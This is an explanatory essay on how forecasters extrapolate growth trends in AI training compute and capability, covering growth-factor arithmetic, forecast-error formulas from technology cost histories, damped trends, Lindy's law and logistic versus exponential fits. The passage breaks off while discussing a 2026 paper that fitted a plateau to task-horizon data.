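# Extrapolating long-run growth trends in forecasts of AI compute and capability

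## What a growth projection claims

A growth projection is a forecast that assumes a quantity will keep growing at its past rate until some later date. Much of what people now expect of artificial intelligence (AI) rests on such projections. A typical example is *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on AI development. The report estimates how fast developers had been increasing the computation they use for their largest models, carries that rate forward, and concludes that the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much computation to train as the largest models at the time of the report.

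A simpler way to forecast is to assume that nothing changes. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, calls this a zeroth-order approximation. It often works. For example, the share of US government spending that went to social protection in 2015 was close to its average over the previous five years. But it fails for quantities that grow several-fold in a year, so a growth projection assumes a constant growth rate instead of a constant level.

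### The vocabulary

The *record* is the past data a forecaster uses to estimate a growth rate. The *forecast distance* is the time between the last data point and the date forecast. The *base* is the value from which growth is counted, and the *target* is the future value or achievement whose plausibility is in question. In the 2030 report, the record covers a little over 14 years, the forecast distance is about five years, and the base is the largest models at the time of writing.

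The *growth factor* is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year. Epoch AI gives a range of 4x to 5x a year for training compute, with a midpoint of 4.5x. A quantity that multiplies by 4.5 in a year has grown by 350%, not 450%, because the growth excludes the original value. The *doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double at a constant growth factor. At 4.5x a year, it is log 2 divided by log 4.5, or about 0.46 years (5.5 months). An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm of 4.5 is about 0.65, so the quantity gains 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and takes roughly 18 months to grow tenfold. The *cumulative multiple* is the value at the end of a period divided by the value at the start. Five years at 4.5x a year gives 4.5 to the fifth power, or about 1,850x.

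Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current growth rates, gives most of its figures in several of these notations. The table lists three of the figures alongside the worked example. The percentages for the two faster series and every value in the five-year column are calculated from the growth factors.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Percentage growth | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Multiple after five years |
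|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 49% | 1.7 years | 0.17 | about 7x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 150% | 9 months | 0.40 | about 98x |
| Worked example | 4.5x | 350% | 5.5 months | 0.65 | about 1,850x |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.7 | about 3,100x |

An annual growth factor of 5 is only twice a factor of 2.5, but after five years the gap between the two series is 32-fold. A cumulative multiple also means little without the period it covers. The same dashboard puts the growth of training compute since 2020 at about 10,000x, which is 5x a year over not quite six years but would be a little over 2x a year over twelve.

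### Why exponential growth plots as a straight line

A quantity with a constant growth factor grows exponentially. If the base is B and the growth factor is g, then the value after t years is

V = B × g^t

On an ordinary chart, where each centimetre up the side adds the same amount, such a series hugs the bottom and then shoots upward. At 4.5x a year, the final year of any such chart accounts for more than three quarters of its height, and the earlier history is nearly invisible. A logarithmic scale gives each centimetre to the same *multiplication* instead, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of both sides shows what this does to the curve:

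log V = log B + t × log g

This is the equation of a straight line. Its starting height is log B and its slope is log g, so a steeper line means a larger growth factor. The line bends down if growth slows and up if growth speeds up. Large errors look small on a logarithmic chart. A forecast that misses by a factor of three is off by about half an order of magnitude, which is only a twentieth of the height of an axis that covers ten orders of magnitude.

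According to Epoch AI, exponential growth arises when a quantity grows in proportion to its current value, as invested money does. For AI, the proposed feedback loop is that more computation yields more useful models, those models earn more revenue, and the revenue justifies spending more on the next round. A straight line on a log-scale chart is not enough to establish how firmly that loop holds, because it shows only that the growth factor stayed roughly constant over the period recorded. That question needs other empirical evidence.

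### The quantities that AI forecasts project

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). It grows because developers run more chips in parallel, run them for longer, and buy better ones. It suits projection well because it is a physical count with a true zero, so "1,000 times as much" has a literal meaning. The base still needs to be chosen carefully. Epoch AI gives its projection for 2030 both as 1,000x and as 10^29 FLOP, which together imply a base of 10^26 FLOP. A separate Epoch AI summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Rounding may explain part of the difference, but a factor of five in the base equals about 13 months of growth at 4.5x a year.

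*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a better training method reaches the same test score with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Forecasters often multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date and call the product *effective compute*. If training compute grew 4.5x a year and efficiency 3x (a figure chosen only for illustration), effective compute would grow 13.5x. Efficiency is harder to project than training compute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, point out that much of the gain may come from techniques that companies never publish. Efficiency growth may also depend on compute growth. Epoch AI cites some evidence that researchers need large amounts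 of compute to find the improvements, in which case a slowdown in compute would slow efficiency gains too.

*Capability* is what the models can do, and forecasters mostly track it with two measures. The *task horizon*, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human needs. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew roughly 3.3x a year. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model a single score, which combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the researchers behind the index, uses scores from its method to make simple forecasts of future capability.

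Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the index's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Scores of 30 and 50 would have worked as well, so the step from 130 to 150 is not a 15% gain in capability. The trend is therefore an addition of 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. The same models can show linear growth on one measure and explosive growth on another.

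### Four premises

Written out as an argument, a growth projection has four premises:

1. The series measures one stable thing.
2. That thing grew at a known rate over the record.
3. The causes of the growth will persist to the target date.
4. The target corresponds to a known value of the series.

If all the premises hold, the number of years to the target equals log(target ÷ base) divided by log(annual growth factor). At 4.5x a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes about 4.6 years. A forecast of human-level AI also needs the premise about the target, but a forecast of training compute doesn't, because its target is already a number of FLOP.

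Extrapolating a growth trend assumes that the measure stays the same over time. If it changes, the fitted rate mixes real growth with changes in the measure, and the projection extends both. Training compute is a mild example. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then train it further for particular skills such as reasoning (post-training). Epoch AI mentions reports that post-training could soon use as much compute as pretraining. A series that counted only pretraining would then miss half the total, which is less than six months of growth at 4.5x a year. Capability scores can be distorted more seriously. Sarma and colleagues list ways a score can rise without any improvement in the underlying ability, such as test questions leaking into the training data or developers tuning their models to the test. Epoch AI concedes the problem but replies that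 developers overfitted to earlier benchmarks too, and that real abilities improved anyway as models solved them. That is a fair reason to trust the direction of a trend, but it gives less support to the exact slope.

A growth projection assumes that the growth rate is known, and any error in that rate compounds over the forecast. Epoch AI's growth estimate for frontier language models has a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. After one year, the high end is 1.5 times the low end, but after five years the two ends give total growth of about 1,000x and 7,800x. The estimated rate also depends on when the data begin, and a single rate fitted across a change in trend doesn't describe growth on either side of the change. Epoch AI reports that additions of AI computing power grew roughly 6x in 2023 but have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. It also reports that the index of capabilities has risen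 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

A growth projection depends on the causes of past growth persisting, so it can be right about the past and still fail if one of them runs out. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that longer runs have supplied about a third of the total scaling since 2018. A run that takes too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips and methods. The same analysis puts the economic limit at about nine months, which runs would reach around 2027 on trend. Without the 1.4x from longer runs, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x, which over five years gives about 580x instead of 3,100x. Developers could keep overall growth on trend by using more chips, but the projection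 would then depend on chip purchases growing faster than they have so far, and the past trend alone is no evidence for that.

Even a correct growth projection cannot date an achievement unless forecasters know which value of the series corresponds to it. Epoch AI accepts that compute scaling does not predict when general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human, will arrive. Existing benchmarks may leave out the human tasks that are hardest for AI, and on some tasks models have improved little with scale so far, so there is no trend to extend. Estimates of the required compute based on the human brain or evolution vary widely.

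How much an uncertain target affects the forecast date depends on the growth rate. At 4.5x a year, each order of magnitude of uncertainty about the target moves the date by only 18 months, so a forecaster who trusts the trend can know little about the target and still predict the decade in which it will be reached. At 2x a year, the same uncertainty moves the date by more than three years. Uncertainty about the target therefore matters much less while the causes of fast growth persist.

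### Trend continuation as a baseline

Past data gives the least support to the premise about causes, because that premise concerns the future. Epoch AI argues that forecasters should examine how a quantity has grown recently, investigate why, and assume by default that the growth will continue "unless there is some obvious reason to prevent this". Part of the justification is that this baseline is common in forecasting and earlier work on AI used it. Another part is that someone who had extended the 2020 trend in training compute could have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

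The check provides some evidence, but it is a single case, which the authors looked up after the event, at a forecast distance of four years. They call extrapolation a strong baseline "particularly over shorter time periods". The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever expects a change, so the forecast depends heavily on what counts as "obvious". In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, the authors examined investment, data, electrical power, chip production and delays in communication between chips, and judged that none was clearly an obstacle before 2030. This procedure leaves out any obstacle that nobody has thought of. However, by 2024 training compute had outgrown whatever difficulties looked serious in 2020, and a forecaster who had lowered the projection for each of them would have been less accurate than one who extended the trend in a straight line.

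Expert judgement is the main alternative that needs no data series. Experts can weigh considerations that no chart contains, such as whether current methods lack something essential. But their answers are unstable. Sarma and colleagues, in a text largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116.

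Other forecasters model the causes directly. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, then estimated when developers could afford it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback that occurs when AI speeds up AI research. Such models can represent a bend in the curve before it happens, which a fitted line cannot. But they depend on parameters that historical data do not determine, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological estimates shift the forecast by decades. These models also still rely on extrapolation, because they need a projection of how much compute will be available in each future year.

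## Length of the record and size of the forecast error

Even if the causes of past growth persist, a growth projection can miss because the forecaster estimated the growth rate from a limited record and because future years will bring new shocks. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for the size of the resulting error and tested it on the cost histories of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. The error depends on the length of the record, how far ahead the forecast extends, and how erratically the series has moved from year to year.

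### Shocks that fade and shocks that accumulate

Real data never sit exactly on a straight line, even on a log-scale chart, and a forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes about the misfit. Let y be the natural logarithm of the series and μ its average change per year (about 1.5 for a series that grows 4.5x a year). The usual approach is a regression on time:

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

Here e_t is a deviation that belongs to year t alone. If a developer trains an unusually large model one year, the forecast for the next year is back on the line. A *random walk with drift* treats the same event differently:

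y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year's value starts from the previous year's, so one unusually large model raises every later value by the same amount. After t years the series has moved by μt plus the sum of the shocks n_1 to n_t.

Suppose a record has 15 yearly changes whose standard deviation, in natural logarithms, is 0.5. If the regression is the right description, the textbook formula for its prediction error gives a 95% range of about a factor of 2.5 above or below the forecast at five years, and 3.4 at fifteen. If the random walk is right, the factors are about 16 and 355. The ranges differ this much even though the two models can fit almost the same line to the same points.

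A short record is rarely enough to tell which model is right. Farmer and Lafond's series typically covered 15 or 20 years, much too short for the standard statistical tests. They preferred the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

The choice also affects the central forecast, because a regression forecast continues from the fitted line, while a random-walk forecast continues from the latest data point, however unusual that point is. In a random walk, the best estimate of the growth rate is the logarithm of the last value minus that of the first, divided by the number of years between them, so the values in between have no effect on it. This matters for AI because a chart may show hundreds of models but cover only a few years. The extra models help to measure how erratic the series is, but if it is a random walk, only more years of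 data can improve the estimate of how fast it grows.

### The error formula

The *volatility*, K, is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in y. Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes on record (so m + 1 years of data) and forecasts τ years ahead by adding τ times the estimated growth rate to the latest value. The error will be

error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the τ future shocks

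Each future shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute τK². The estimated μ is an average of m noisy changes, which gives it a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, and so multiplies the variance by τ². That contributes K²τ²/m. After allowing for the fact that the forecaster has to estimate K too, and counting the error in units of that estimate, Farmer and Lafond get

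expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction at the front of the formula accounts for K being estimated from the same short record. It is 2 for a record of five yearly changes and 1.17 for fifteen, and the formula has no finite value for three or fewer.

Inside the bracket, the term τ comes from future shocks and would remain even if the growth rate were known exactly. The other term, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated growth rate. It shrinks as the record gets longer but grows with the square of the forecast distance. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back (τ = m). With a 15-year record, the uncertain growth rate accounts for a quarter of the expected squared error at five years, half at fifteen, and two thirds at thirty. The expected error does not change abruptly at τ = m. Lindy's law, the rule that something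 of unknown lifespan should last about as long as it already has, gives the same distance for other reasons.

An interval for the growth rate alone, such as Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x a year for frontier language models, covers only the τ²/m term. With a record of about six years and a forecast distance of five, that term is 4.2 and the τ term is 5. If training compute behaves like a random walk, compounding the two ends of the interval leaves out more than half of the expected squared error.

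### A worked example

With an illustrative volatility of 0.5, a typical shock multiplies or divides the year's value by about 1.65, on top of the trend. To get a 95% range, the forecaster multiplies K by the square root of (τ + τ²/m), then by the critical value of the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The t distribution has fatter tails than the normal distribution, which allows for the uncertainty about K.

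For a record of 15 changes and a forecast five years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 6.67, and its square root is 2.58. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 1.29, and multiplying that by the critical value of 2.145 gives 2.77. This value is in natural logarithms, so the range runs from the central forecast divided by e^2.77, or about 16, to the central forecast multiplied by the same factor.

| Yearly changes in record (m) | Forecast distance (τ) | τ + τ²/m | Critical t value | Root-mean-square error, as a factor | 95% range, factor either way |
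|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 years | 6.67 | 2.145 | about 4 | about 16 |
| 7 | 5 years | 8.57 | 2.447 | about 6 | about 36 |
| 15 | 15 years | 30 | 2.145 | about 19 | about 355 |

The top row roughly matches Epoch AI's 2030 projection for training compute in length of record and forecast distance. The middle row is closer to the task-horizon trend, whose record starts in 2019.

An error of a factor of 16 in either direction around a central forecast of 1,850x (five years at 4.5x a year) gives a range from about 116x to about 29,000x. Growth of 4.5x a year covers a factor of 16 in roughly 22 months, so the forecast is quite useful for estimating when models will reach a given size, even though it gives little information about how large they will be in a given year. The forecast also gets the direction of the trend right in this example, because even the bottom of the range is more than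 a hundredfold increase.

These results depend strongly on the volatility, which appears in the exponent. In the top row, a volatility of 0.25 would reduce the factor from 16 to 4, and a volatility of 1 would raise it to about 250.

### The test on 53 technologies

The formula follows from the random-walk assumption, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They took a past date, estimated the growth rate from the five most recent yearly changes, forecast every later year on record, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Then they moved the date forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The data were mostly unit costs, drawn largely from a Santa Fe Institute database, and covered chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing.

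The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that each year's change contains a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors fitted the observed ones at every distance, though only at the edge of the error bars for forecasts one year ahead.

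The value θ = 0.63 was chosen to match the errors, so the agreement in overall size does not independently confirm the model. It is more impressive that a single value works for all twenty distances. But estimates of θ from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, and a model with that value failed the paper's test of how the errors were distributed. The paper attributes the gap to the imprecision of estimating θ from short series. The value 0.63 could also be absorbing something else, such as growth rates that change over time.

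When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 8, 12 and 16, the forecast errors fell roughly as they would if growth rates were stable, so the longest record tested was the best. This counts against AI forecasters fitting only the latest few years of a series, unless there is separate evidence that the trend has changed. The forecasts were also almost unbiased. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to about 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

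The test is smaller than the count of 6,391 forecasts suggests. Forecasts from neighbouring starting dates share most of their data, and a long series yields far more forecasts than a short one. By the paper's counting rule, the 79-year series for US milk supplies about a fifth of the total. The paper accounts for the overlap by simulating many artificial datasets of the same shape, and the results were similar when every technology had equal weight. Still, the evidence comes from 53 histories, and the chemical ones stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year.

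The test supports the claim that the size of forecast errors is predictable, but predictable errors can still be large. The price of solar panels, for example, had fallen about 10% a year over a record of 33 yearly changes, with a volatility of 0.15. Working in 2013 prices, Farmer and Lafond forecast from this record that the decline would very likely continue to 2030, but they still gave a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

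### Faster growth and larger shocks

The technologies that improved fastest were also the most volatile. Across the 53 technologies, a straight-line fit gives a volatility of 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (in natural logarithms) and accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. The table gives examples, with improvement factors calculated from the paper's rates.

| Technology | Improvement per year | Volatility |
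|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 1.02x | 0.02 |
| Solar panels | 1.11x | 0.15 |
| Laser diodes | 1.43x | 0.29 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 1.57x | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 1.65x | 0.24 |
| Hard disk drives | 1.79x | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 2.3x | 0.83 |

Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this pattern. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, as financial investment does, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

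Some AI series fall inside this range. AI chip performance per dollar, for example, has grown at close to the rate for laser diodes. Training compute and the task horizon have grown faster than DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample. If the straight-line fit held at such rates, a series growing 4.5x a year would have a volatility of about 1.16. The paper also fits a straight line with both axes logarithmic, which gives 0.68. For a 15-year record and a five-year forecast, these volatilities give 95% ranges of a factor of about 630 and about 43, compared with 16 in the worked example.

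Neither number should be given much weight. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than about 13% a year, so there is little evidence for the fast end of the relationship, and extending it to 4.5x a year is a bold extrapolation. Training compute may also behave differently, because developers choose how much to spend on a model, while improvement at a chemical plant depends on learning that nobody can set in advance. A series made up of record-setting models also cannot go down. An analyst with AI data should measure the volatility directly. Still, given the pattern, anyone who assumes that a very fast trend is also very steady should justify that assumption.

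Fast growth makes the forecast date less sensitive to uncertainty about the *target*, but it does not necessarily reduce the effect of uncertainty about the *trend*. If shocks grow in proportion to the growth rate, the error measured in years of progress stays about the same however fast the series grows. On the straight-line fit, the 95% range for the five-year forecast above equals a little over four years of trend growth in either direction.

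### Selection, trend breaks and correlated shocks

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen about 14% a year. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they used the whole record to decide which to drop. A forecaster at the time could not have known which promising technologies would later stall, so the published errors are probably somewhat too small. AI forecasters face a similar problem, since people chart training compute and task horizons because these have grown so much.

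Trend breaks are a different problem, because the model gives each technology a single growth rate that cannot change. Breaks did occur in the data and contributed to the errors in the test, and the authors conclude that they are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to ...". That conclusion applies to the average over many technologies. For a single series that has just changed course, the formula will give a range centred on the wrong slope. A forecast of AI computing power made at the end of 2023, just before growth slowed, would have had this fault.

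Correlated shocks are easier to handle, because the formula can include them. If one good year tends to follow another, shocks add up for a while before they start to cancel, and the series drifts further from its trend. A funding boom that lasts several years would have this effect on training compute. The factor of 16 in the worked example becomes about 26 with θ = 0.25 and about 37 with θ = 0.63. For short records, the adjusted formula is only approximate.

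Perhaps the most serious limitation for AI is that almost all the tested series were costs per unit, whereas training compute is mostly a measure of scale. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond report exploratory work on production volumes, which seemed more likely than costs to depart systematically from exponential growth, but they give no tested error formula for volumes. Ranges like those in the worked example are therefore better read as a lower bound on the uncertainty about training compute than as a calibrated forecast.

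### Forecasts from cumulative production

A natural response to these errors is to forecast costs from something that causes them to fall, rather than from the passage of time. One long-standing candidate is experience. In many industries, unit costs have fallen by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, a pattern known as Wright's law. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of hindcasting test on 51 of the technologies and compared forecasts from cumulative production with forecasts from time alone.

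The production-based forecasts used the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. Despite this large advantage, they did only slightly better. The errors of the two methods were also highly correlated, so when one was far too optimistic, the other usually was too.

The explanation is mostly arithmetic. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, a constant percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. For solar panels, the natural logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that growth. The product, 0.121, equals the yearly decline from fitting cost against time. Yearly production can fluctuate, but adding it up smooths out the fluctuations. For an industry growing about 10% a year, Lafond and colleagues' formula implies that cumulative production is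 only a little over a fifth as volatile as yearly production. Wright's law could forecast better than a time trend only if cumulative production had grown unevenly, and in most of these industries it had not.

A causal variable therefore does little to narrow a forecast while it follows a smooth trend. It becomes useful when someone might push it off that trend. If a government doubled its orders for solar panels, a forecast based on the calendar would not change, but one based on cumulative production would, provided that production drives costs down rather than merely rising as they fall. Similarly, as long as training compute grows steadily, it is hard to tell from past data whether progress in AI capability depends on compute or on time, though the two explanations would predict different rates of progress if compute growth slowed.

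### Damped trends

Farmer and Lafond's central forecast always continues at the full past growth rate, and only the range around it widens. Research on business forecasting has often favoured a more cautious central forecast, in which the trend itself fades. The standard version is the *damped trend*. In the ordinary linear method, the forecast h periods ahead is the current level plus h times the current trend. The damped method replaces h with the sum

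φ + φ² + … + φ^h

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster fits to the data. If φ = 1, there is no damping. If φ = 0.9, five periods ahead add 3.7 periods' worth of trend, and the forecast eventually levels off after nine periods' worth. Like a logistic curve it has a ceiling, but it slows from the first step. Applied to the logarithm of a series growing 4.5x a year, φ = 0.9 would cut the five-year multiple from about 1,850x to about 260x.

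Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared the damped and linear methods on 1,001 series from a forecasting competition, mostly business and economic data. On average, the damped forecasts missed by 16.2% and the linear ones by 18.1%. The difference was small one period ahead (8.3% against 8.7%) and larger eighteen periods ahead (21.7% against 24.8%). Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the damped method to 3,003 series from another competition and found that the best fit involved some damping in 84% of them, or in 70% with a different way of choosing the starting values.

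How far this advantage applies to AI depends on the kind of series that produced it. In a subset of 111 series from the earlier study, damping helped with quarterly and monthly data, whose trends were erratic. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, and the fitted method damped only about a fifth of them. Overall accuracy on yearly data was about the same with or without damping. A rival system that damped every series did worse on strong trends, where its long-range forecasts fell well below the data. The longest forecasts in the study reached only six years ahead for yearly data and eighteen months for monthly data.

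Another mismatch is that the linear method in these tests extends a straight line through the series itself, while AI forecasters extend one through its logarithm. An exponential forecast rises much faster than the linear ones that overshot, and Gardner and McKenzie called an exponential trend "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. The competition results therefore give some reason to worry about exponential extrapolation in general, but they do not show how much to damp the trend in a series that has grown exponentially for a decade or more. Farmer and Lafond's data are closer to this case, and undamped forecasts of those data showed no significant bias for about the first 11 years.

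Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, give a checklist for cautious forecasting. They advise forecasters to damp a trend when the series is variable or unstable, and report that doing so reduced errors by 12% on average across eight papers. They also advise damping when the forecast distance exceeds the length of the record, where, by the error formula, most of the error comes from uncertainty in the growth rate. The reported reduction in that case is 43%, but it comes from one paper. They had no comparative studies to support their advice to use the longest relevant record, so Farmer and Lafond's result on longer records is useful evidence.

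Gardner himself, in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), thinks the rule about distance goes too far in advising forecasters to damp such a trend towards zero or average it with similar series. He regularly forecast how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers would redeem, and mergers and new redemption rules had often made most of the old data irrelevant. His usable record was then shorter than the forecast distance, but he had strong reasons to expect growth throughout. He would rather fit φ to the data, so that a strong trend is left nearly undamped, though he concedes that this method may still forecast too little growth in strongly trending series. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, likewise accept the checklist's main ideas for average cases but oppose applying it automatically.

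The two views are closer than they look, because Armstrong and colleagues define a conservative forecast as one consistent with everything known about the situation, and say explicitly that predicting less change is not conservative when the evidence favours more. On either view, a forecaster who projects an AI trend further ahead than its record goes back needs evidence about what drives the growth, because such a short record does little to establish its rate.

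## Whether the curve stays exponential, flattens or steepens

A forecaster can't determine from the random walk or the damped trend whether an AI trend will keep its shape. Looking at the same charts, some people expect exponential growth to continue until a specific cause stops it, some think it has begun to level off, and others expect each doubling to come sooner than the last.

### Lindy's law

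The blogger Scott Alexander argues for expecting exponential growth to continue in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens into a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, but objects that nobody can tell from this when the flattening will come. He argues that the best forecast comes from understanding the process. For example, an epidemiologist can predict when cases will level off by knowing how fast a disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. Without such knowledge, he argues, a forecaster should use Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted.

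The law follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. If the forecaster happens to look at a random moment in its life, the fraction already over, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than t further years only if that fraction is below T/(T + t), and the chance of this is T/(T + t) itself. So

chance that the trend ends within t years = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

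Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years. The chance that the trend ends within another two years is 2/9, or 22%, the figure he gives. The chance of ending reaches one half when t equals T, so the median time the trend still lasts is seven years. The mean is infinite because the chance of the trend continuing falls so slowly that very long durations dominate the average.

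Alexander describes the seven years both as an average and as a median. The phrase "about as long again" fits either, but they give different results. His 22% comes from a distribution with a median of seven years. A distribution from the same family with a *mean* of seven years has a survival chance of (T/(T + t))², which gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years and a median of only 2.9 years.

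The choice of starting date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, the start of the deep-learning boom | 14 years | 13% | 26% | 14 years |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 7 years |
| 2024, when growth sped up | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 2 years |

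Alexander tells forecasters to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours the bottom row. Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since September 2024, and the task horizon also seems to be growing faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The two intervals don't overlap, although the longer period includes most of the shorter one. If the trend did change in 2024, Alexander's rule gives even odds that it changes again by 2028.

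Lindy's law gives the probability that a trend will change, but not the direction of the change. The last change was an acceleration, and the fast phase could end with a return to the older, slower exponential rather than a plateau.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random point in its course is also doubtful. People write about a trend once it has become spectacular, and if that tends to happen late in its course, the law overestimates how much longer the trend will last. The law is still a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else, and it rebuts the claim that AI progress must be about to flatten merely because all growth eventually does.

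### Predictions of flattening that came too early

Alexander supports the default with cases where experts expected a curve to bend and it didn't. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling at a constant pace. He notes that South Korea's rate may have flattened last year. The World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's annual report, repeatedly forecast that new solar installations would level off, but in his account they grew at the same rate every year.

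He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases show that experts can predict a plateau too early, but not how often they do. The solar forecasts are also scenarios that assume particular government policies, so part of the error comes from those assumptions rather than from a belief about the curve. Farmer and Lafond's nearly unbiased hindcasts are a better guide to how trends usually behave, although they too come from a selected sample.

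Alexander also gives a case in which growth stopped. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it reached its physical limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record stalled at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An engineer could have predicted the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have predicted that no replacement would follow. Either prediction would have been a reason to forecast a plateau, which the speed data alone did not show.

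### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic. With a ceiling C, an early growth rate k and a midpoint at time t₀, it is

H(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Growth in absolute terms is fastest at the midpoint, also called the inflection point, where the curve has reached exactly half its ceiling. Well before then, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is very nearly

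H(t) ≈ C × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

Well below its ceiling, a logistic curve is nearly an ordinary exponential. The ceiling C and the midpoint t₀ affect this early stretch only through the product C × e^(−kt₀), where k is the growth rate, so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve the same. Early data therefore determine the growth rate but not the ceiling. With a doubling time of 196 days, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by only 21 months, and raising it 1,000-fold delays it by a little over five years.

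The logistic and exponential curves take a long time to separate. At any moment, the logistic equals the original exponential multiplied by (1 − H/C), where H is the logistic's current value and C is its ceiling, so it is 1% below the exponential at 1% of its ceiling and 10% below at 10%. With a 196-day doubling time, a 10% shortfall is about a month's growth, which ordinary scatter between models would hide.

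Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expresses exponential and logistic growth as equations. An exponential grows at a rate of kA, where A is the current level and k is a constant. A logistic grows at kA − kA²/C, where C is the ceiling, and the second term is negligible until A gets close to C. Someone who expects a plateau is claiming that such a term exists. Early data can't refute that claim or show how large the term is.

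On a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the midpoint value, so it can be measured once the data pass the midpoint. The claim that the midpoint has already passed is therefore specific, and new data can test it quickly.

### A fitted plateau and the models that followed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026) that METR's task-horizon data do not show exponential growth. METR had reported that logistic fits put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to data for 15 models and got an inflection point in June 2025, about eight months before they published.

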